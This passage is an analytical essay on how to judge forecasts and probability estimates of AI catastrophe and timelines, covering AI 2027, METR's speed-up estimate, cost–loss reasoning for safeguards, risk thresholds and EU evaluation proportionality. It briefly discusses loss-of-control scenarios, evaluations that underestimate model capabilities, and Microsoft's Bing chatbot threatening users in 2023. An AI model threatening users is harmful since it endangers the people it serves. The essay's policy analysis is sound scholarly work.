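### Correcting a forecast against evidence

Forecasts of how soon AI will reach some ability can be proved wrong much sooner than forecasts of extinction. In 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what happened. They had predicted that AI would score 85% on a test of programming skill by the middle of 2025, and the best score was 74.5%. They had predicted annual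 revenue of $18 billion for OpenAI, and it reached about $20 billion. Overall, they judged that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later raised that figure to about 75%.

The group has since changed its forecasts several times. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for AI that could replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported only slightly shorter timelines in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Less than three months later, they revised their forecasts much more sharply.

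The main reason was a report by METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, which had spent 11 weeks studying the AI company Anthropic with access to internal data and staff. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports METR's estimate that the combined test scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI's own contribution now accounted for about 80% of the extra 0.9, or 0.72, so AI alone would be making progress about 1.7 times as fast.

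In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) admit that this surprised them. Under even the most aggressive version of their model, a speed-up of that size by November 2026 had less than a 4% chance. They then threw out the model's simulated futures that did not match METR's estimate. In the rest, the median date for AI that could replace a company's human researchers was February 2027. Simpler methods, such as extending recent trends, gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. All of them now think such AI will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

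The new evidence has weaknesses. The 80% was a guess, and METR's public version omits the key support for its account of the causes. Different assumptions about how hard the tests were gave speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9. If the speed-up was 1.1 and AI contributed the same share, AI sped up progress by a factor of only about 1.08, which would not be surprising. A single outcome with a 4% probability under a model also does not prove the model wrong. Lifland and colleagues nevertheless concluded that their model was wrong and looked for the fault, but they reached no firm answer.

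Their behaviour makes sense only if the earlier forecast could be mistaken about the world. If they had cared only about whether their dates were useful, for instance in persuading governments to act, they would have had no reason to change the model because of a report on one company's test scores. The correction concerned timing, though, and has much less bearing on the risk of extinction. Raising the chance of very capable AI from 80% to 100% in the three-step model would raise its output from 10% to 12.5%. The rest of the estimate depends on assumptions about what happens after people build such AI.

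### Checking the assumptions one by one

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) argue in *AI going rogue?* that nobody can prove or disprove distant scenarios in which AI threatens humanity's existence, so readers can only judge how plausible they are. They searched two databases of academic journals in September 2024 and reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers, looking for the unstated assumptions behind claims of such a threat. To help readers judge plausibility, they offer a list of questions about how an author defines AI, what kind of growth the author expects, and whether the author considers money, materials and politics.

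Many of the papers fared badly. Some treated it as almost certain that AI would become conscious, without explaining how. An argument that AI must be conscious to be dangerous depends on an unsolved problem in the philosophy of mind. Other arguments do not depend on consciousness. The one by Leonard Dung, an author in the review, requires only that AI be better than people at things like planning, persuasion and hacking, which researchers can test.

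Bareis and colleagues also found that hardly any of the papers discussed the chips, electricity and investment that AI needs. One exception is a paper by David Thorstad, who argues that AI cannot keep improving at an accelerating rate because hardware gains are slowing and new ideas are getting harder to find. METR's findings count against a general slowdown so far, but they do not show that progress can keep accelerating for decades, which some of the scenarios require.

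Another complaint is that authors infer general ability from success at games and benchmarks. The complaint also applies to Anthropic's evidence, since most of the tests in METR's combined score had clear goals and verifiable answers. AI may be improving more slowly on tasks without those features.

A risk estimate can also depend on assumptions that the number doesn't show. Bareis and colleagues cite Alexey Turchin, who put the chance of AGI within a few years at 5% and assumed that any AI as capable as people would threaten humanity's existence from the start. Someone who accepted the 5% but thought that only one such system in five would be dangerous would put the risk at 1% instead.

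Bareis and colleagues think calculations like this make speculation look objective. They are right that a percentage can impress people more than the reasoning behind it deserves. But a number can also make a disagreement easier to find, as it does here, because a critic can see exactly which step to reject.

Their last question is who is speaking and whether that person gains from the attention. A company that sells AI may benefit from talk of how powerful AI will become. This is a good reason to check its claims carefully, but they could still be true.

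The review goes too far in concluding that these futures are closer to "wishful worries" than to priorities for policymakers. Finding that many authors argue badly for a conclusion does not show that it is false or even unlikely. The review also left out books, blogs and reports, where much of the debate takes place, so it may have missed the best arguments on either side.

The questions are more useful for testing a particular estimate. Suppose the 50% chance of losing control in the three-step model came from an argument that a conscious AI would want its freedom. If a critic shows that nothing supports this, and the remaining evidence justifies only a 10% chance of losing control, the estimated risk of extinction falls from 10% to 2%. Anyone who had claimed that the evidence supported a 10% risk of extinction was wrong, and the critic can show this before 2100.

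## Judging AI risk estimates as inputs to decisions

If a critic corrects an estimate of extinction risk from 10% to 2%, that may or may not change what a government ought to do. As Funtowicz and Ravetz would expect, it depends on what the government wants the estimate for.

### Four uses for one number

Someone who only wants to rank risks can use estimates that are all three times too high, because the order will still be correct. But errors are rarely the same size across a list. Estimates of asteroid strikes are based on records of past impacts, while estimates of AI takeover are based on judgement, so the first may be nearly right and the second wrong by a factor of a hundred, which could change the ranking.

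A company that will release a model only if the risk is below some limit needs its risk estimate to be accurate, at least near the limit. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) report in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* how other industries set such limits. The British nuclear regulator treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and as broadly acceptable below one in a million. If two estimates for the same plant differed by a factor of more than a hundred, the risk could be unacceptable by one and broadly acceptable by the other, and some estimates of AI risk differ by that much. The company also has a reason to want a low estimate, so outsiders need to be able to check how the company reached it.

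A government deciding how much to spend on a safeguard can tolerate a large error in a risk estimate, as long as the estimate and the true risk are both above or both below the level at which the safeguard becomes worth its cost. But it also needs to know how much the safeguard would help and how bad the catastrophe would be.

A false number may persuade the public as well as a true one, and one offered sincerely may fail to do so. The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, recall that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described her views as techno-optimistic because she put the risk of AI doom at only 15%. This bewildered experts. Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve the term "techno-optimistic" for people whose estimate was about a thousand times lower.

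### When the disagreement matters

Suppose a safeguard would halve the chance that AI causes a catastrophe. If p is that chance, L the loss and C the cost of the safeguard, the safeguard saves pL/2 on average. By the cost–loss rule, it is worth buying when

p/2 > C/L.

The table applies this to three estimates: 0.4% (close to the superforecasters' median in the 2022 tournament), the experts' 3%, and the 10% from the three-step model.

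| Cost of the safeguard, as a share of the loss | Risk at which it starts to pay | If the risk is 0.4% | If the risk is 3% | If the risk is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | Buy | Buy | Buy |
| 1% | 2% | Don't buy | Buy | Buy |
| 10% | 20% | Don't buy | Don't buy | Don't buy |

People whose estimates differ by a factor of 25 should still agree on whether to adopt the cheapest safeguard and whether to adopt the most expensive one. The difference in their estimates affects the decision only for the safeguard that costs 1% of the loss it would prevent.

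The same calculations show how much better evidence would be worth. Suppose an official thinks the three estimates are equally likely to be right. Their average is about 4.5%, so she should buy the safeguard that costs 1% of the loss. Research that revealed the true figure would change her decision only if it turned out to be 0.4%. She would then avoid spending 1% of the loss to save 0.2%, a net saving of 0.8%. A one-in-three chance of that saving is worth about 0.27% of the loss, so she could reasonably spend up to a quarter of the safeguard's price on the research. For the other two safeguards, the research would be worth nothing to her because no result would change her decision.

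The official has to use the average of her estimates, even though an average can describe them badly. Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, calculates a best estimate of 1.6% for catastrophe from out-of-control AI but warns that "means are misleading" when uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude. Bates prefers to show the whole spread, which is more informative and shows that the risk is more likely than not to be below 3%. But suppose there is a 90% chance that the risk is 0.1% and a 10% chance that it is 20%. The average is then 2.09%, just enough to justify the 1% safeguard, even though the risk is very probably tiny.

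### A disputed loss and an unclear baseline

Two people who agree that the risk is 3% can still disagree about whether to buy a safeguard. Suppose an economist counts only the people alive today, while a philosopher also counts everyone who might have been born later and puts the loss 100 times higher. A safeguard that costs 10% of the loss as the economist counts it costs 0.1% of the loss as the philosopher counts it. On all three estimates of the risk, the economist should reject the safeguard and the philosopher should buy it.

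If the loss is large enough, any risk above zero will justify almost any expense. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal punishment makes it rational to believe in God. The probability hardly matters, since 0.0001% leads to the same conclusion as 10%. Comparisons between safeguards against the same catastrophe are less vulnerable to this problem. A safeguard that removes 30% of the risk for $1 billion gives more protection per dollar than one that removes 50% for $5 billion, whatever the size of the risk or the loss.

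A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay raised a different problem in a comment. Astronomers can estimate the chance that a large asteroid will hit the earth if nobody tries to deflect it. AI has no such baseline, because companies try to make their systems controllable anyway in order to sell them. As a result, it is often unclear which precautions a forecaster has assumed. Suppose she thinks the risk is 6% without a safeguard and 3% with it, expects governments to adopt it, and reports 3%. An official who mistakes 3% for the risk without the safeguard, and halves it, will think the safeguard saves 1.5% of the loss, when by her estimates it saves 3%. If the safeguard costs 2% of the loss, he will wrongly reject it. The 2025 survey of 272 experts reduced this problem by asking for figures both with and without new precautions.

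### The case for leaving the probabilities out

Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments acting on AI risk estimates, though they don't object in principle to giving probabilities for unique events. Their first reason is political. A government that limits people's freedom should be able to justify it to them, especially when the burden falls much more on some than on others. If it restricts the open release of AI models, the people and companies who would have used those models lose something now, and a forecaster's hunch is not enough to justify that loss to them.

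A forecaster could justify a risk estimate by pointing to similar past events. Car insurers do this, and their estimates may vary by about 20% depending on which drivers they compare. For extinction from AI, people have tried comparisons with the extinction of animals, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths. None of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, considers counting the deaths that AI has already caused. The trend would probably imply a very low risk, but it would describe today's systems rather than the ones people fear.

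A good theory could also support a risk estimate. Astronomers have seen thousands of small asteroid impacts and know roughly how the frequency of impacts falls with asteroid size, so they can estimate how often a civilisation-ending one should occur. Nobody has a comparable theory of how people might lose control of AI.

That leaves judgement, and participants in the 2022 tournament disagreed widely. A quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it close to zero. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' reasons and found mostly the kind of speculation anyone might offer.

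They also argue that a good record on other questions would not show whom to believe. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one of them never gives a probability below 1%. It would take about a trillion forecasts for the Brier score to show reliably that the other is better. They conclude that nobody can detect a habit of overestimating rare events. This is too strong, because their calculation averages over events of every kind, and an evaluator could look only at the events to which someone gave 1%. If the true chances were one in a million, almost certainly none of 300 such events would happen. If 1% were accurate, there would be only a 5% chance of that result. But nobody has 300 questions that resemble human extinction, so their argument still holds for extinction.

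Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who think AI could transform the world are more likely to study it and some communities treat a high estimate as a sign of commitment. They also blame the logarithmic score, which imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who gives 0% to something that then happens. They say this makes it rational for an unsure forecaster to report the high end of her range. But they explain in a footnote that the score rewards reporting the average of the range. The average may be well above the middle of the range, but it is the figure an official needs to decide whether to buy a safeguard.

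They conclude that governments should choose policies that make sense across a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. This advice reflects the view in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, where they expect AI to transform the economy over decades, much as electricity did, because organisations adopt inventions slowly. They want governments to make society more resilient to accidents and misuse, and they oppose restricting who may build AI.

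### Whether a government can do without a number

Hickman (2024), who works at the forecasting website Metaculus, replied in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that probabilities for such events are useful in general and can be useful for policy. The best argument for this view is that a government has to act as if it had a number. If it rejects a safeguard that costs 1% of the potential loss and would halve the risk, it acts as if the risk were below 2%. Stating the figure at least lets other people challenge it.

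The reply is sound, but it does not make the figure any better supported. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that a government needs less justification for leaving people alone than for restricting them. They put the burden of proof on those who call for restrictions. That is a value judgement, as Funtowicz and Ravetz said of Nordhaus, but it is a reasonable one and they make it openly.

They are less consistent when they say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. Another reader pointed out that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident about what would raise it. The prediction that AI will spread slowly is also a forecast that needs support. METR's finding that Anthropic's models have been improving faster is evidence against slow technical progress, but weaker evidence of how quickly hospitals or factories will change.

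A third option is to keep the probability and ask for more information alongside it. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn 2026), a brief from a Georgetown University think tank, uses the example of a die of which you have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. You might put the probability of rolling a star at 1/3. Lohn adds two measures, Belief and Plausibility. Belief is the degree to which the evidence supports a star, which is 1/6 because you know of only one star among the six sides. Plausibility is 4/6 because only two sides are certainly blank, and the gap between the two measures is your ignorance about the three unseen sides.

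Lohn calculates the probability of catastrophe by dividing the weight of evidence for it by the total weight of evidence for and against it. An expert who says 25% might therefore have complete evidence, with a weight of 25% for catastrophe and 75% against. Or she might have a weight of 0.1% for, 0.3% against and 99.6% ignorance. Lohn therefore wants policymakers to also ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it will not.

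The answers would help an official judge whether more research could change the estimate, but they would not always help her decide. With 99.6% ignorance, Belief is 0.1% and Plausibility is 99.7%. The middling safeguard becomes worthwhile at 2%, which lies between them, so she still could not tell whether to adopt it. Combining experts' estimates also requires more assumptions. Two experts who are 15% and 20% sure of catastrophe have a combined Belief of 32% if the rest of each answer means ignorance, but only 3% or 4% if it means confidence that no catastrophe will happen.

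### When waiting for evidence does harm

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that requiring too much evidence before governments commit themselves makes that evidence harder to get. They count Narayanan and Kapoor among a varied group of people who want strong evidence first.

Evidence for judging AI risk estimates is limited partly because companies hold much of it. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause. Technology companies also employ or fund many of the researchers who might study such failures. A clean safety record is also weak evidence about the risk of rare disasters. The space shuttle Challenger flew safely nine times before it broke apart in 1986. A shuttle with a one-in-ten chance of disaster on every flight would complete nine flights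 safely 39% of the time.

Casper and colleagues add that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries called for more research in order to delay regulation. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, later described the demand for scientific proof as "always a formula for inaction and delay". This history is a good reason to ask who benefits from waiting, but it cannot show that a given risk is real, because a company would also want to delay rules against a danger that did not exist.

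Casper and colleagues' stronger argument is about which rules need evidence. Some rules limit what companies may do, such as a ban on a food ingredient, while others limit how they do it, such as a requirement to print nutrition facts on the packet. The researchers accept that ignorance can be a legitimate reason to postpone a ban, but they think it is a reason to hurry with rules that produce information. They list 15 goals for such rules, including registering advanced models, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. By their count, Britain and the United States had each fully met only one of these goals as of February 2025, by setting up an institute to study AI.

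Registering a model costs little, and Casper and colleagues are probably right that the main burden is some unnecessary paperwork. Independent risk assessments cost more. Companies may also fill in forms selectively, so the researchers want regulators to see the full documents and courts to be able to compare them with those of other companies.

The two sides are closer than they first appear. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and incident reporting could easily be one. The two sides disagree mainly about whether to restrict development itself, where the downsides are large and the decision may depend on a risk estimate that nobody can justify. Gathering information first works only if there is time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this an "evidence dilemma", because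 acting early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting may leave people unprotected.

### How evaluators and regulators judge fitness

Since August 2025, the European Union has required companies to evaluate their most advanced general-purpose models for serious risks. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) examines how much evaluation a regulator may demand. Under EU law, an evaluation must be suitable (it provides enough information about the risk), necessary (a less burdensome evaluation would not work as well) and balanced (its burden does not clearly outweigh its benefit).

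An evaluation is judged informative enough based on whether it is realistic, specific to the risk, rigorous, and sensitive enough to detect changes in what a model can do. This is a fitness-for-purpose standard, but the law sets the purpose, which is to learn about the risk. A company therefore could not meet it with a test designed to make its model look safe.

Mougan and colleagues suggest starting with cheap tests and moving to costlier ones until the evaluators are confident enough. One cheap test of hacking ability, HonestCyberEval, tells the model which piece of software contains the flaw. A model that fails even with this help is unlikely to manage a real attack, but a pass is only weak evidence that it could. Suppose evaluators initially think a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and expect a dangerous model to pass 95% of the time and a harmless one 40%. A failure cuts the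 chance of danger to about 1%, while a pass raises it only to 21%.

These figures assume that the test shows what the model can do. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) warn in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that evaluators may give a model fewer attempts or worse tools than later users will have. If a dangerous model would pass only 60% of the time as a result, a model that failed would still have a 7% chance of being dangerous. Whether the cheap test is fit for screening thus depends on how much more the model could do with those users' attempts and tools, which the evaluators may not know.

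A test of an AI system's abilities also does not measure how likely people are to be harmed. Engineers in the nuclear and space industries estimate the likelihood of harm by tracing each chain of events that could end in disaster and judging the probability of every step. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to AI. Wisakanto and colleagues prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. Because there is so little data, assessors choose from broad bands of likelihood and severity and write down their evidence and assumptions.

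Broad bands are good enough for sorting large risks from small ones. They are less useful for deciding on the 1% safeguard, because a band from 1% to 10% includes some risks that justify it and some that don't. When a team still disagrees after discussion, it keeps the highest well-supported estimate to avoid understating a danger. This is sensible for a warning but can distort a ranking. If three assessors all put the risk of a cyberattack at 5%, and put the risk of an engineered pandemic at 0.1%, 0.1% and 12%, the pandemic will rank higher even though its average estimate is lower.

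Most AI companies that have set limits define them by capabilities, such as whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Koessler and colleagues think limits on the risk itself would be better in principle, but that risk estimates are still too unreliable. They recommend that companies use risk limits to help decide where to set capability limits, and treat a breach of a risk limit as one consideration among several.

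They also recognise that a limit gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. One of their remedies is to have a different person judge each step towards a biological attack. If an attack needs five steps with a 50% chance each, the chance that all five succeed is about 3%. A single assessor who lowered each estimate to 40% would cut that to 1% without giving any figure that looked absurd. Separate assessors would find this harder to coordinate, although they could still share a bias.

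Better estimates would not settle how much risk to accept. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. They think regulators have the most legitimacy to decide how much risk is acceptable for AI.

Ziosi and colleagues find problems with the limits companies now use. A capability limit shows that harm is possible but usually doesn't account for how likely it is. Many developers also measure only the risk a new model adds to a baseline, which may be a competitor's model or their own previous one. If each release may add 10% to the risk from the one before, ten releases can all pass while the risk grows to 2.6 times its original level. Ziosi and colleagues also note that cost–benefit analysis works poorly under deep uncertainty and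 for harms that have no price. The safeguard table has the same limitations, and is more useful for showing which disagreements matter than for settling them.

### Borrowed and exaggerated numbers

An estimate that suits one purpose can do harm when someone uses it for another. In 2024, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. The question defined parity by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the estimate under that definition but thought it meant little for policy. A minister who saw only the headline might have started planning for machines that could do every job.

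Readers could make the same mistake with Lohn's Plausibility. A figure of 99.7% may mean only that experts have almost no evidence against a catastrophe, but in a newspaper it would look as if catastrophe were nearly certain. Lohn suggests that "alarmingly large plausibility numbers" may motivate more aggressive policy, but that policy would rest on a misunderstanding if people supported it because they took the numbers for probabilities.

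Exaggeration causes similar trouble. Suppose an adviser believes the risk is 3%, which is high enough to justify the 1% safeguard, but she tells the government it is 10% to make sure the safeguard is bought. The government buys it, so her number was good by the standard of fitness for her purpose. Another department then uses the 10% figure to assess a second measure, which would also halve the risk but costs 4% of the loss. At a risk of 10%, the measure appears to save 5% of the loss. If her real estimate is right, it saves only 1.5%, and the department spends more than twice what the measure is worth.

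The adviser could not have foreseen every later use of her figure, just as a laboratory that publishes a table of bacteria cannot foresee every use of the table. An honest 3% would have served both departments. Companies can do the same harm by understating a risk. If a company reports 0.4% to get a model past a release limit, a hospital may then rely on that figure when deciding how much to spend on protecting its computers.

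Officials may learn to correct for exaggeration. If they expect advisers to triple their estimates, they can divide by three. But then they will turn an honest adviser's 3% into 1% and reject a safeguard that was worth buying.
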